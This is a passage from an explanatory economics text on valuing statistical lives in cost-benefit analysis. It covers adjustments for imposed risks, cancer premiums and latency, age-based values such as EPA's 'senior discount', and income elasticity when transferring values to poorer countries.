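Johnson shows how easily Posner's result changes by raising the research benefits to $350 million a year and lowering the value of a life to $35,000. These changes turn the loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. He appears to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, and restoring it lowers the gain to about $950 million. Most of the change comes from the higher research benefits, so the example is little help in deciding how to value lives.

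The probability of disaster matters far more. Parson reports that a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the upper limit at 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven laboratory, which runs the Long Island collider, produced limits from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. The table applies both prices to three of these probabilities, with Posner's discounting over ten years.

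| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss at Posner's price | Expected loss at Johnson's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $500 million | $25 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN limit) | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (lowest Brookhaven limit) | $10,000 | $500,000 |

The collider's net benefit is $400 million before counting the risk. Using Posner's probability, it fails the cost-benefit test at both Posner's and Johnson's prices for a life, while using the lowest Brookhaven limit, it passes at both. The choice of price changes the result only for probabilities in between, such as the CERN limit, where the collider passes at Posner's price and narrowly fails at Johnson's.

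## Applying wage-based values to imposed and public risks

When an agency values the deaths that cleaner air would prevent, it usually borrows a VSL from studies of other risks, mostly accidents at work. Economists call this benefit transfer, the use of a value measured in one setting to judge a policy in another. The OECD describes several ways to do it. An analyst can use studies that closely match the policy. These give the most accurate value, but they usually don't exist for a new technology. Otherwise, the analyst can start from an average of many studies and adjust it where the evidence supports doing so.

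Analysts often adjust the VSL only for income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, for example, scales the HHS value by income to cover 182 countries, for use on environmental and climate risks. It does not adjust for the type of risk because how risk type affects the VSL is uncertain.

The table shows how a worker in a dangerous job differs from a resident of a polluted town, and how each difference should affect the resident's VSL.

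| Difference | Worker | Resident | Expected effect on the resident's VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | People who mind danger less than most | Everyone in town | Higher |
| Choice | Took the job | Did not choose the pollution | Higher |
| Payment | Receives extra wages | Usually receives nothing | Higher, but only for large risks |
| Control | Can take some care | Can do little | Higher |
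| Who gains from more safety | Mainly the worker | The whole town | Unclear |

People who live near an untested technology are mostly in the resident's position.

### Who bears the risk

Wage studies estimate the average American VSL at about $9 million (Viscusi 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*). Workers in high-risk jobs have a VSL far below that average, while those in safer jobs have a VSL of $20 million or more. Suppose half the adults in a town have a VSL of $5 million and the other half $20 million. The town's average VSL is $12.5 million, but a study of the first group alone would estimate it at $5 million, only 40% of the true average.

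This problem is smaller when a study covers the whole labor market, as many American ones do. The gap between jobs also reflects income as well as taste, since Viscusi names income as a principal reason that VSLs differ. But even a study of all workers leaves out children and retired people, who are also exposed to air pollution.

Viscusi and Gentry (2015) found similar VSLs for vehicle deaths on the job and other deaths at work. Viscusi cites this as support for using wage-based values in road safety. The result suggests that the kind of accident matters little. But all the deaths were work-related, so it can't show whether people value safety differently when nobody pays them to face the danger.

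### Choice and control

Evidence on choice and control comes mainly from surveys. *Annexe 4* (2020), part of a British government review, covers 32 articles on how the setting of a risk affects the value of reducing it. In one of them, Subramanian and Cropper (2000) found that people placed a lower value on reducing deaths with air bags than on reducing deaths from car exhaust. The reason may be that people choose to drive but can't choose what they breathe, or that the two measures prevent different kinds of death.

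Other surveys give mixed results on whether choice matters. Tsuge and colleagues (2005) found an effect in Japan. Chilton and colleagues (2002) found none, and Vassanadumrongdee and Matsuoka (2005) also found none in a survey about air pollution, which is closer to the case of the polluted town.

The results for control are similarly mixed. Rowlatt and colleagues (1998) suggested valuing the prevention of a death 50% more highly on the London Underground than on the roads, because Underground passengers can do nothing about their own safety. Vassanadumrongdee and Matsuoka found that control affected what people would pay, but three other surveys found no significant effect.

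The evidence is more consistent on blame. Carlsson and colleagues (2010) found that people would pay more to prevent a road accident if someone else caused it. Covey and colleagues (2010) found a higher value for protecting train passengers than for protecting trespassers on the tracks. These findings might support a higher VSL for pollution if residents saw themselves as blameless, but the people Mendeloff and Kaplan (1989) asked felt partly responsible for pollution and offered less to prevent those deaths than deaths from obstacles in the road. People may feel responsible because they drive and heat their homes.

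Experts may also know little about the danger of a new technology. Vassanadumrongdee and Matsuoka found that people would pay more to reduce risks they thought experts understood poorly. Tsuge and colleagues found some sign of the opposite, and Chilton and colleagues found no effect.

Differences in value between risks can also reflect people's beliefs about their likelihood. In a later survey by Chilton and colleagues (2006), respondents valued preventing a death in a public fire 5.5 times as highly as preventing a drowning. *Annexe 4* reports that the apparent premium for dreaded deaths more or less disappeared once the team allowed for how likely people thought each death was.

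A 50% premium, like the one for the Underground, would raise the HHS central value from $14.1 million to about $21 million. An agency that tests its results at the official high value of $21.5 million already allows for a premium of this size. If the premium is real, though, the central estimate is a third too low for every imposed risk.

### Private devices and public programs

A worker who moves to a safer job gains safety mainly for herself, while cleaner air protects everyone in town. This difference can raise or lower what people say they would pay in surveys. Someone may offer less for a public program because she hopes others will pay for it or doubts the government will run it well. She may offer more because she wants her neighbors to be safe too.

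Svensson and Johansson, in *Willingness to pay for private and public road safety in stated preference*, report that people in earlier surveys would pay significantly less for a public risk reduction than for a private one of the same size. Alberini and Ščasný, in *Context and the VSL*, surveyed people in Italy and the Czech Republic and found the reverse. According to *Annexe 4*, the VSL in their survey was about €2 million higher when a public program delivered the safety. A 2012 survey by Alberini and others found a smaller public premium of €0.95 million for cancer risks, but Dekker and colleagues (2011) again found lower payments for public programs. *Annexe 4* suggests that free-riding and concern for others may have varied between the samples. If so, agencies have no general correction to apply to a wage-based VSL.

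Surveys that ask directly about concern for others can produce very large values. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1988) asked people in Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a hazard for themselves and for larger groups. On average, they said they would pay about five times as much to protect everyone in the state as to protect only themselves, and about six times as much to protect everyone in the country. Counting this concern in full would raise a VSL of $9 million to $45 million or more.

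But the United States then had nearly 40 times as many people as North Carolina, and extending protection to the whole country raised people's offers by only about a fifth. People may care most about those who live nearby. The answers also resemble the fixed sums that people offer in failed scope tests, so the fivefold figure is a poor basis for policy.

### When concern for others adds to the total

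Even if people sincerely care about each other, it may be wrong to add that concern to the benefits. Theodore Bergstrom made this argument in 1982 and illustrated it in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) with Alice and Bob, who live together and could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. Alice would get a study, worth $100 a month to her, and Bob would get a lounge, worth $100 a month to him. Each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have theirs. The benefits seem to total $300, enough to justify the extra rent.

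If they split the rent, however, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and is $25 worse off. Alice cares about Bob's wellbeing half as much as her own, so his loss is as bad for her as losing another $12.50. The $300 total includes her pleasure that he has a room but leaves out her regret that he pays rent. When both are counted, the apartment is worth taking only if the rent is less than $200, the sum of what each would pay for their own room.

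The same reasoning applies to a tax that pays for cleaner air. A person who cares about her neighbors' overall welfare is glad that they are safer and sorry that they have less money. If the tax costs them more than the safety is worth to them, her concern is a reason to oppose the program. Wage studies measure only what workers would give up for their own safety, but an agency has no reason to add to those estimates for this kind of concern.

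Bergstrom's later paper qualifies the rule. A project can fail the test and still benefit everyone, because a generous person may accept a personal loss to help someone she cares about. But she might do just as well by giving that person money. Bergstrom proves under standard assumptions that when no such gift would leave everyone better off, expanding a public good can't benefit everyone if people's private values for a little more of it add up to less than its cost.

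Concern for others does add to the total when people care about their neighbors' safety but not about their neighbors' other wants. If Alice wanted Bob to have the lounge and did not mind what he paid for it, she would gain $50 from his room and lose $25 on her own, so the larger apartment would be worthwhile. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, shows that the full amount people would pay for others' safety belongs in the VSL if and only if their concern for others is limited to safety. When people care about both safety and other wants, the right figure lies between the private value and the full total.

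People probably care about both the safety of others and their overall welfare. Many would rather give a poor family medical care than the same amount in cash, which suggests that they care about health in particular. But most would mind a safety tax that left the family short of food. The economist Per-Olov Johansson proposed that surveys could separate the two motives by telling respondents that everyone else will pay exactly what the program is worth to them. Other people would then be no better or worse off overall, so anything respondents offered beyond the value of their own safety would reflect concern for the safety of others alone.

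### Consent and compensation

Unlike a resident downwind of a new factory, a worker who takes a dangerous job for extra pay has agreed to the risk, at least if she knows about it and has other options. An agency that asks what the resident would pay for clean air is assuming that the factory has a right to pollute. If the resident has a right to clean air, the agency should ask how much money she would accept to give it up.

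For small risks, the payment people require to accept an increase in risk should be almost the same as the amount they would pay for an equal reduction. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014) compared workers who moved to riskier jobs with workers who moved to safer ones and found no statistically significant difference in their VSLs. But these workers accepted their new jobs, so the result may not hold for people who had no say in the risks they face.

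For larger risks, the question matters even in theory. The table applies the earlier worked example to a factory that endangers 10,000 residents who each spend $60,000 a year.

| Risk to each resident | Expected deaths | Most they would pay to avoid it | Deaths multiplied by the ordinary VSL | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $10.6 million | $10.8 million | $11.0 million |
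| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $92 million | $108 million | $132 million |

If the factory brings everyone else a net gain of $120 million, a 1 in 1,000 risk passes the test if we use the ordinary VSL but fails if we use the amount residents demand. With a 1 in 10,000 risk, the choice of measure would almost never change the decision.

Some residents do receive something like a wage premium. Homes near hazardous waste sell for less, so a family that knowingly moves there gets a cheaper house in return for the risk. A family that lived there before the waste arrived bears the risk and also loses part of the value of its home.

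A higher price does not replace consent either. Cost-benefit analysis requires only that the people who gain from a project could compensate those who lose, whether or not they do. The economist John Hicks, whom Bergstrom quotes, complained in 1939 that progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims". Bergstrom therefore recommends treating the analysis as a first step, before asking who will pay and who will be harmed. An agency that uses willingness to accept sets a stricter test for the factory, but residents who receive no money are still worse off if it goes ahead. Requiring every resident's agreement would protect them fully, but it would let one person block a project that the rest of the town wants.

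### One value for every kind of risk

The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments not to adjust the VSL for the type of risk, because the evidence for doing so is not robust enough. It allows exceptions where a country has compelling reasons or good studies of its own. Another argument against adjusting is that fairness requires equal gains in life expectancy to count equally, whatever the danger.

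Using a uniform value also saves more lives for the same money, just as using a constant rate does when risks differ only in size. Suppose a government values preventing a death at £2 million on the roads and £3 million on the Underground. It would approve an Underground project that costs £2.9 million per death avoided and reject a road project that costs £2.1 million. Moving the money to the road project would prevent 38% more deaths.

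The objection to a uniform VSL is that the VSL is supposed to reflect what people want, and they may want more protection from dangers they can't control. If so, a uniform value overrides their preferences in order to save more lives. A uniform value taken from wages also isn't neutral, because it is the price of one kind of risk, job risk. But the surveys disagree too much to show how large the premium for imposed risks should be, so for now it is more defensible to use one value and test a higher one.

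### Viscusi's case for wider use

Viscusi (2020), in *Extending the Domain of the Value of a Statistical Life*, wants to use the VSL for more than new regulations. He points out that agencies use it to decide how strict a safety rule should be, but impose very low penalties when a company breaks the rule and someone dies. He would base the penalties on the VSL too, which would require raising the legal limits on fines. He also sees uses for it in national defense.

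Viscusi's earlier article applies the argument to companies. In 2014, regulators fined General Motors $35 million for failing to report a defective ignition switch. At a VSL of $9 million, that is the value of fewer than four statistical deaths. Viscusi suggests that the company had neglected safety analysis because juries had imposed huge damages on carmakers that weighed the cost of safety against deaths. Those carmakers had valued deaths at the much lower amounts that courts award to families. He wants companies to use the VSL instead, and to have some legal protection if they do so responsibly.

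The case for using the VSL to set penalties is convincing, because a company that expects to pay the full VSL for each death has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing it. If regulators catch only some violations, the fines would have to be higher still. The case for using the VSL in company decisions depends more on what customers know. A driver who buys a cheaper car with fewer safety features has made a choice much like that of a worker who takes a riskier job for higher pay, but drivers who did not know about the ignition switch could not refuse the risk or demand a lower price for the car. The VSL can help a company decide how much to spend fixing such a defect, but it does not justify keeping the defect secret.

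## Whether deaths from cancer are valued more highly

Governments that otherwise use one VSL for every kind of risk have sometimes made an exception for cancer. A cancer premium is how much more, if anything, people would pay to avoid a risk of dying of cancer than to avoid an equal risk of sudden accidental death. People might pay more because cancer patients are often ill for months or years before they die, or because the disease frightens them more than other causes of death. They might pay less because cancer usually develops long after the exposure that causes it, typically 5 to 25 years later for cancers caused by work.

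### How a delay can cancel a premium

McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, combine these effects in one formula. It compares a cancer death with a road death that happens n years earlier:

value of the cancer death / value of the road death = (1 + x) / (1 + r)^n

Here x is the premium for illness and fear when both deaths come at the same time, and r is the yearly rate at which people discount later deaths.

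Suppose the VSL for a road death this year is $10 million, the premium for cancer is 50%, and the cancer death comes 20 years later. At a discount rate of 3%, the cancer death is worth 1.5/1.81 as much as the road death, or $8.3 million, which is 17% less. The premium and the discounting cancel out when the delay is about 14 years. If the VSL for cancer were twice as high as for a road death, they would cancel out at about 23 years.

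Rising incomes can reverse the result again. Hammitt and Liu (2003), in *Effects of Disease Type and Latency on the Value of Mortality Risk*, show that the amount a person will pay today to lower a future risk should equal her VSL at that date, discounted to the present. If her VSL grows by 1.117% a year, the rate HHS assumes for real income, the cancer death in the example is worth $10.4 million today, slightly more than the road death. She will also be older by then, which could raise or lower her VSL.

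### Survey results

In the British survey that asked about safer bus trips (Jones-Lee, Hammerton and Philips, 1985), people said they would pay almost twice as much to prevent a given number of cancer deaths as to prevent the same number of road deaths.

Several later teams avoided questions about money by using risk-risk trade-offs, in which people choose between two dangers. For example, they might choose between living in two towns with different death rates from cancer and car accidents. As in the British chained method, researchers use the risks that people consider equally bad to work out how much worse one outcome is than the other. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1996) used this method, as did McDonald's team and Van Houtven, Sullivan and Dockins (2008) in *Cancer premiums and latency effects*.

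Other surveys asked what people would pay. Hammitt and Liu interviewed 1,248 people in Taiwan about pollution. Hammitt and Haninger (2010) asked Americans about pesticide residues in food. In *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014) asked a national sample of Americans about bladder cancer. The surveys by Alberini and Ščasný also covered cancer. The table draws partly on a review of the field by McDonald and colleagues.

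| Survey | Comparison death | Delay before the cancer | Value of a cancer death relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magat and colleagues, US | Car accident | None stated | No significant difference |
| Hammitt and Liu, Taiwan | Similar disease | Up to 20 years | 1.3, not quite statistically significant |
| Van Houtven and colleagues, US | Car accident | 5 to 25 years | 3 at 5 years, 1.5 at 25 years |
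| Hammitt and Haninger, US | Car accident and other diseases | 1 to 20 years | No significant difference |
| Alberini and Ščasný, Italy and Czech Republic | Car accident | 0 to 10 years | 1.8 to 1.9 in Italy, 2.6 in the Czech Republic |
| Viscusi and colleagues, US | Sudden death | 10 years | 1.2 after allowing for discounting |
| McDonald and colleagues, UK | Road accident | 9 or 24 years | About 1 at 9 years, 0.3 at 24 years |

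House prices give some evidence from real choices. Gayer, Hamilton and Viscusi (2002), in *The Market Value of Reducing Cancer Risk*, studied repeat sales of homes near hazardous waste sites. When a regulator published estimates showing that the cancer risk was relatively low, prices rose by an average of $56 to $87. McDonald's review finds no sign of a cancer premium in this study or in two similar ones.

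### Differences in the comparison death

People in Hammitt and Liu's survey offered a third more to avoid cancer than to avoid another disease with the same symptoms and outlook, so the extra amount reflects fear of cancer rather than a worse illness. The gap between cancer and an accident could be larger because it would also reflect the illness itself.

McDonald's team also tried to isolate the fear of cancer. It asked people to compare a cancer death with a road death, both ten years from now and both following one to two weeks of illness. On average, people considered the cancer death 0.94 times as bad as the road death, which suggests that the word "cancer" alone adds nothing. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.45, so it doesn't rule out the one-third premium found in Taiwan.

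*Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, by Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues, reports a survey of 500 Swedes that compared two cancers with road accidents, cardiac arrest and ALS, a fatal nerve disease. ALS is also slow and frightening, so if people valued avoiding it as highly as avoiding cancer, a special premium for cancer would be hard to justify.

The VSL used for comparison can also come from other research. Viscusi and colleagues valued a cancer case at $10.85 million, 21% more than the median VSL for sudden deaths, which implies a median of about $9 million. Compared with a VSL of $10 million, the premium would be 9%. They also found a larger premium for policies that eliminate the cancer risk entirely, so the result depends partly on the policy a survey describes.

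### Differences in the delay

When a survey doesn't specify a delay before the cancer, respondents have to imagine one. Someone who pictures getting cancer in old age may place a lower value on avoiding it than someone who pictures getting it next year, even if both fear cancer equally. This could explain why Magat and colleagues, whose survey specified no delay, found no premium for cancer.

When surveys state the delay, estimates of how much people discount for it vary widely. The fall from 3 to 1.5 in Van Houtven's survey implies a rate of about 3.5% a year. Hammitt and Liu estimated 1.5%, which lowers the value by about a quarter over 20 years and almost exactly offsets the premium they found. McDonald's team estimated 7.4%, at which a delay of less than six years would offset a 50% premium.

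McDonald's survey gives good evidence that people care about delay and illness, but the premium for cancer deaths could be far from its estimate of 43%. The team interviewed 157 people in Newcastle and calculated both the discount rate and the premium from two questions, about cancer deaths 10 and 25 years away. When the same people compared cancer and road deaths that would happen at the same time, their answers implied that cancer was more than nine times as bad. When they compared cancer deaths 2 and 10 years away, their answers implied a discount rate of about 47% a year. Among those whose answers could be compared, 58% ignored the length of the delay, giving the same answer for 10 years as for 25.

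### Differences in how surveys treat illness

Some surveys describe the symptoms in detail, while others barely mention them, so respondents may be valuing quite different illnesses. McDonald's results suggest that such differences matter a great deal. In the team's statistical model, the value of a cancer death after two years of illness and a five-year delay is 3.2 times that of a road death. With nine months of illness and a 22-year delay, the ratio is 0.23.

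Agencies can include the illness in a cancer premium or value it separately. A 2012 OECD review found no evidence for a cancer premium beyond the illness itself and recommended adding the cost of illness separately. An agency that adds this cost and also applies a premium from a survey that described the illness will count the illness twice.

Herrera-Araujo and colleagues' model divides the value of preventing a case of disease into the value of not falling ill and the value of not dying once ill. If a person values these at $2 million and $8 million, and the disease kills 40% of patients, preventing one case is worth $2 million + 0.4 × $8 million, or $5.2 million. The model doesn't count suffering before death as an extra loss for patients who die. A VSL from workplace accidents also leaves out this suffering, so there is a good case for adding an amount for it when the fatal illness is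 long.

Newer research examines illness directly. *Valuing a reduction in the risk of non-fatal cancer*, from the OECD, reports on a ten-country survey of what people would pay to avoid the physical, emotional and financial burdens of surviving cancer. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describes a 2019 Czech survey that varied patients' quality of life to test how much the severity of cancer affects people's choices.

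### What governments did

In 2001 the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, decided to value preventing a cancer death at twice its standard figure of about £1 million for a road death. It said cancer was the only cause of death that people would pay extra to avoid, and promised research to check the doubling. *Latency, Dread and Cancer Risks*, slides from a project the regulator funded, put the standard value at about £1.5 million in 2007 prices, which would make the value for a cancer death about £3 million. The regulator also funded McDonald's study, which found no support for the doubling. The rule was still in place when the study appeared in 2016.

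The European Commission recommended a smaller premium of 50% around the time of the British decision. In 2011, Cropper and colleagues reported that official assessments in the EU and the UK could still use a higher value for cancer.

EPA proposed a 50% premium for cancer deaths in 2010. It also criticized the usual practice of valuing deaths and illness separately, because the two risks are closely linked. LaPenta, Masatsugu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated Values of Avoiding Cancer Risks by Cancer Site and Population*, concentrate instead on the delay between a fall in exposure and the resulting fall in cancer risk. Very few good studies measure this delay, so they estimate it from data on cancer cases and survival. They provide separate values for fatal and nonfatal risks for 108 types of cancer, and a spreadsheet in which analysts can change the delay, the discount rate and the value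 of each risk.

This is more useful than a single multiplier because cancers can differ greatly in how long they take to develop and how long patients are ill. The surveys give little support for doubling the VSL for every cancer. A modest premium is plausible when a cancer death and another death would come at the same time, but an agency that applies the premium without discounting for the delay will probably overvalue cancers that are decades away.

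### Arsenic in drinking water

In 2001 EPA lowered the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 micrograms per liter, mainly to prevent bladder and lung cancer. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Arsenic Rule Benefits Analysis* (2001) found two mistakes in how the agency had handled the delay between cleaner water and fewer cancers. In its main estimate, EPA assumed that the cancer risk would fall to its new level as soon as the water became cleaner, which gives the highest possible benefit. In its alternative estimates, it assumed that no cancers would be avoided during a fixed delay and that the full benefit would then arrive at once.

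The reviewers explained that the relevant delay is the time between a cut in exposure and the fall in risk, which they called the cessation lag. This lag can differ from the time between first exposure and cancer. Someone who has drunk contaminated water for decades may benefit sooner than someone who has just started drinking it. Across a population, the number of cancers avoided would rise gradually.

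The table shows how much these assumptions matter. It uses EPA's VSL of $6.1 million and a 3% discount rate, and assumes the rule is permanent. Each figure is the average value of a death avoided, with deaths avoided immediately counted in full. The 20-year periods and the premiums are illustrative, not EPA's estimates.

| When the risk falls | No premium | 50% premium | 100% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
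| Immediately | $6.1 million | $9.2 million | $12.2 million |
| Evenly over 20 years | $4.7 million | $7.0 million | $9.3 million |
| All at once after 20 years | $3.4 million | $5.1 million | $6.8 million |

The highest value is 3.6 times the lowest. A 50% premium more than makes up for a gradual fall in risk over 20 years, but not for a full 20-year wait.

The reviewers endorsed the $6.1 million but saw no adequate basis for adding a value for illness before death. They would accept adding medical costs, as a lower bound on what avoiding the illness is worth. They also thought EPA could estimate deaths from heart disease, diabetes, hypertension and skin cancer, which it had left out of its benefit calculations. Including them could raise the estimated benefits without any cancer premium.

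The Cato Institute's *Costly Benefit*, a critique of the rule, estimated that the rule's costs would exceed its benefits by more than $100 million a year. A 50% premium would add about $3 million for each cancer death avoided immediately, so the premium alone would close that gap only if the rule prevented at least 33 such deaths a year. If the risk fell evenly over 20 years, the rule would have to prevent at least 43.

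## Adjusting the value for age and income

Most wage studies cover workers in rich countries who have decades left to live. An agency that applies the VSL from these studies to a retired person or a Tanzanian farmer has to decide whether to adjust it.

### Lives and life-years

A safety rule can only delay a death, and some rules delay it much longer than others. To allow for this, analysts can use the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), which is a value per expected year of life gained. They seldom measure it directly. They usually take a VSL and divide it by the number of years that a person of average age in the study could still expect to live, often counting later years for less. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, give the formula:

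VSLY = r × VSL / [1 − (1 + r)^−L]

Here L is the number of years of life left and r is the yearly discount rate. Kniesner and Viscusi use an average VSL of $12 million in 2022 dollars, a rate of 3%, and 39 remaining years for a 40-year-old. Discounting reduces the 39 years to the equivalent of 22.8, so each year is worth about $526,000. The table applies that value to an 80-year-old, who is assumed to have nine years left.

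| | Age 40 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | 39 | 9 |
| Years left, discounted at 3% | 22.8 | 7.8 |
| Value of avoiding a death, with discounting | $12 million | $4.1 million |
| Value of avoiding a death, without discounting | $12 million | $2.8 million |

Discounting future life-years narrows the gap between the values for younger and older people, because it reduces the value of distant years more, and only younger people have those years. Robinson and colleagues advise against discounting when analysts use life-years to test a result. People's preferences vary too much to justify a single rate, because in surveys some people discount their future years, some don't, and some value later years more.

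Valuing life-years is most useful when a policy extends life only briefly. If a drug gives a dying patient six more months, valuing each year at $526,000 makes the gain worth about $260,000, whereas counting it as a death avoided would make it worth $12 million. For ordinary safety rules, the method depends on assuming that a year is worth the same at every age. If that were true, the VSL would fall steadily from birth.

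### The VSL over a lifetime

In theory, the VSL can rise or fall with age. An older person has fewer years to gain by surviving, which lowers the numerator of the VSL formula. But she may also have more savings and less time to spend them, so a dollar is less useful to her, which lowers the denominator. If the gain from surviving fell by 40% and the usefulness of a dollar fell by half, her VSL would rise by 20%. Young adults have the most years ahead, but they often have little money and can't easily borrow against future pay.

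Wage studies find that the VSL rises and then falls over working life. Aldy and Viscusi (2008) estimated it by age, adjusting for differences between generations. Kniesner and Viscusi report those estimates in 2022 dollars as $6.1 million for an 18-year-old, $14.3 million at the peak at age 46, and $9.4 million at 62. Earnings follow a similar path. A constant value per life-year fits these estimates poorly. At $526,000 a year, a 20-year-old with 58 years left would have a VSL of $14.4 million, more than twice the wage-based estimate for an 18-year-old. In the wage data, the value per life-year varies with age and peaks at $686,000 at 54.

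The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* reports the same rise and fall in a study of American car purchases by O'Brien (2018) and a survey by Brey and Pinto-Prades (2017). But Herrera-Araujo and Rochaix (2020), who combined wage data with workers' medical histories, found that the VSL falls with age without rising first. Evidence on the oldest people is weaker still, because the wage estimates stop at 62 and surveys of older people find either a decline or no change.

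Children can't reveal a VSL of their own, so researchers study what parents pay to protect them. Surveys often find values about twice as high for children as for adults. Parents' purchases don't clearly support this difference. A study of car prices found similar values for children and adults, and a study of bicycle helmets found lower values for children. In 2012 the OECD recommended a value for children 1.5 to 2 times the adult value. Its newer guidance advises against any adjustment for age because the evidence is not robust enough.

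### EPA's "senior discount"

In 2003 EPA faced protests for using a lower value for older people in an analysis of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's proposal to cut pollution from power plants. The main analysis valued every death avoided at $6.1 million, as the Federalist Society notes. An alternative analysis used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for those over 70, a discount of 37%. In 2000 Canada had used a value 25% lower for people over 65, and in 2001 the European Commission had recommended a value that declines with age.

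The estimated benefits of Clear Skies were $93 billion in the main analysis and $11 billion in the alternative, which was about twice the program's cost. The age discount, which critics blamed for the difference, can explain only part of it. Even if everyone saved had been over 70, valuing each life at $2.3 million instead of $6.1 million would have left about $35 billion in benefits. Other assumptions must account for the rest. Much of the fall to $35 billion also comes from the lower value for younger people, $3.7 million, which would have cut the benefits to about $56 billion if applied to everyone.

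Opponents called the policy the "senior death discount". They blamed John Graham, the White House official in charge of reviewing regulations and a co-author of the air-bag surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reported that a study for a rule on snowmobile pollution had used the same 37% discount. EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, was then touring the country to hear older people's views on environmental policy, and *Is the Price Right?* (Herz-Roiphe, 2010) says protesters met her at every stop. At the last stop, in Baltimore on May 7, she gave in and said, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making," as quoted in Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003).

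The discount was also hard to defend on the evidence. It made the VSL drop suddenly at 70, an age that the wage estimates don't cover. EPA also made no adjustment for children, although counting their remaining years of life would have raised their VSL. Kniesner and Viscusi favor using one VSL for all ages in most cases, and valuing life-years only when life is extended very briefly. The dispute returned during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most of the people who died were old.

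### How fast the VSL rises with income

With an income elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by 1%, so people at every income level would pay the same share of their income for a given reduction in risk. With a higher elasticity, poorer people would pay a smaller share than richer people, as they might if food and rent already take most of their money.

The OECD estimated the income elasticity from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its main comparisons across countries give 1.0 to 1.1, and it recommends 1. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analyzed 953 estimates from wage studies and found 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. They attribute much of this difference to income, because the elasticity appears to be higher among poorer people.

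There is less evidence on how the VSL changes as a country grows richer. According to the OECD, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) used wages in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997 to estimate the income elasticity of the VSL. If rising incomes caused the whole increase in the VSL over those years, the elasticity was between 2 and 5. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.91 after the team allowed for workers choosing their own combination of pay and risk.

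### From the United States to a poor country

Most poor countries have no good VSL studies of their own, so analysts adjust a value from a richer country:

VSL in the new country = original VSL × (income in the new country / income in the original country)^elasticity

The table starts from an American VSL of $9.4 million and an average income of $57,900, the 2015 figures that Robinson and colleagues use. Incomes are adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

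| Average income in the new country | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1.2 million | $160,000 | $21,000 |
| $5,000 | $2.8 million | $810,000 | $240,000 |
| $25,000 | $6.2 million | $4.1 million | $2.7 million |

At an income of $1,000, raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 cuts the VSL by almost 90%. An elasticity of 0.5, which fits some American data, implies implausibly that people would spend $124, about an eighth of a year's income, to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. An elasticity of 1.5 gives a VSL of $21,000, only 21 times yearly income. Robinson and colleagues treat 20 times as the minimum, because they expect an average adult's VSL to be at least as high as her future earnings.

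Robinson and colleagues prefer an elasticity of 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries, but the evidence for it is thin. They found 26 suitable studies from 15 countries, none of which is still classed as low-income. They excluded estimates that seemed too high or too low relative to income, leaving 15 with an average implied elasticity of 1.5. An estimate could be excluded for being a larger multiple of income than the American VSL. Any such estimate from a poorer country implies an elasticity below 1, so this test ruled out low elasticities in advance.

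The choice of income elasticity can change which projects a poor country approves. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* puts the average VSL in low-income countries at $360,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $60,000 with an elasticity of 1.5. A clean-water project that costs $100,000 per death avoided would pass a benefit–cost test only at the higher value.

The choice of elasticity matters less when the starting value comes from countries with more similar incomes. The OECD starts from its average value for low- and middle-income countries, about $1 million, and gets $240,000 for Tanzania with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with 1.5. The result also depends on how analysts measure income. In 2015, Malawi's average income was $340 at market exchange rates but $1,120 after adjusting for its lower prices. Viscusi and Masterman use exchange rates, which helps explain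 why their values go as low as $45,000, for Burundi.

### One value for rich and poor

American agencies raise the VSL as the country grows richer, but they don't use a lower value for poor Americans. Supporters of a uniform value say that it treats people as equals and avoids the insult of officially pricing some lives below others. A uniform value is also simpler, and if a rule protects the whole population, the average VSL gives the right total for what people would pay for that protection.

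In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2023) replies that a uniform value can hurt the poor people it seems to respect. A poor family may buy a safe car instead of a safer, more expensive one because it needs the money for other things. Requiring everyone to buy the safer car takes that choice away. Poor buyers might misunderstand the risk, but Sunstein argues that regulators would have to show this rather than assume it.

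In most of his examples, poor people have a VSL of $1 million, rich people have one of $20 million, and the government uses an average of $10 million for everyone. Suppose a rule lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and costs an average of $60 per person. At the government's value, the benefit is $100 each, so the rule passes. A poor person would pay only $10 for the same protection, so she gains only if her share of the cost is less than that.

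| Who pays | Poor person's cost | Her gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same | $60 | Loses $50 |
| Mostly richer people | $5 | Gains $5 |
| Only richer people | $0 | Gains $10 |

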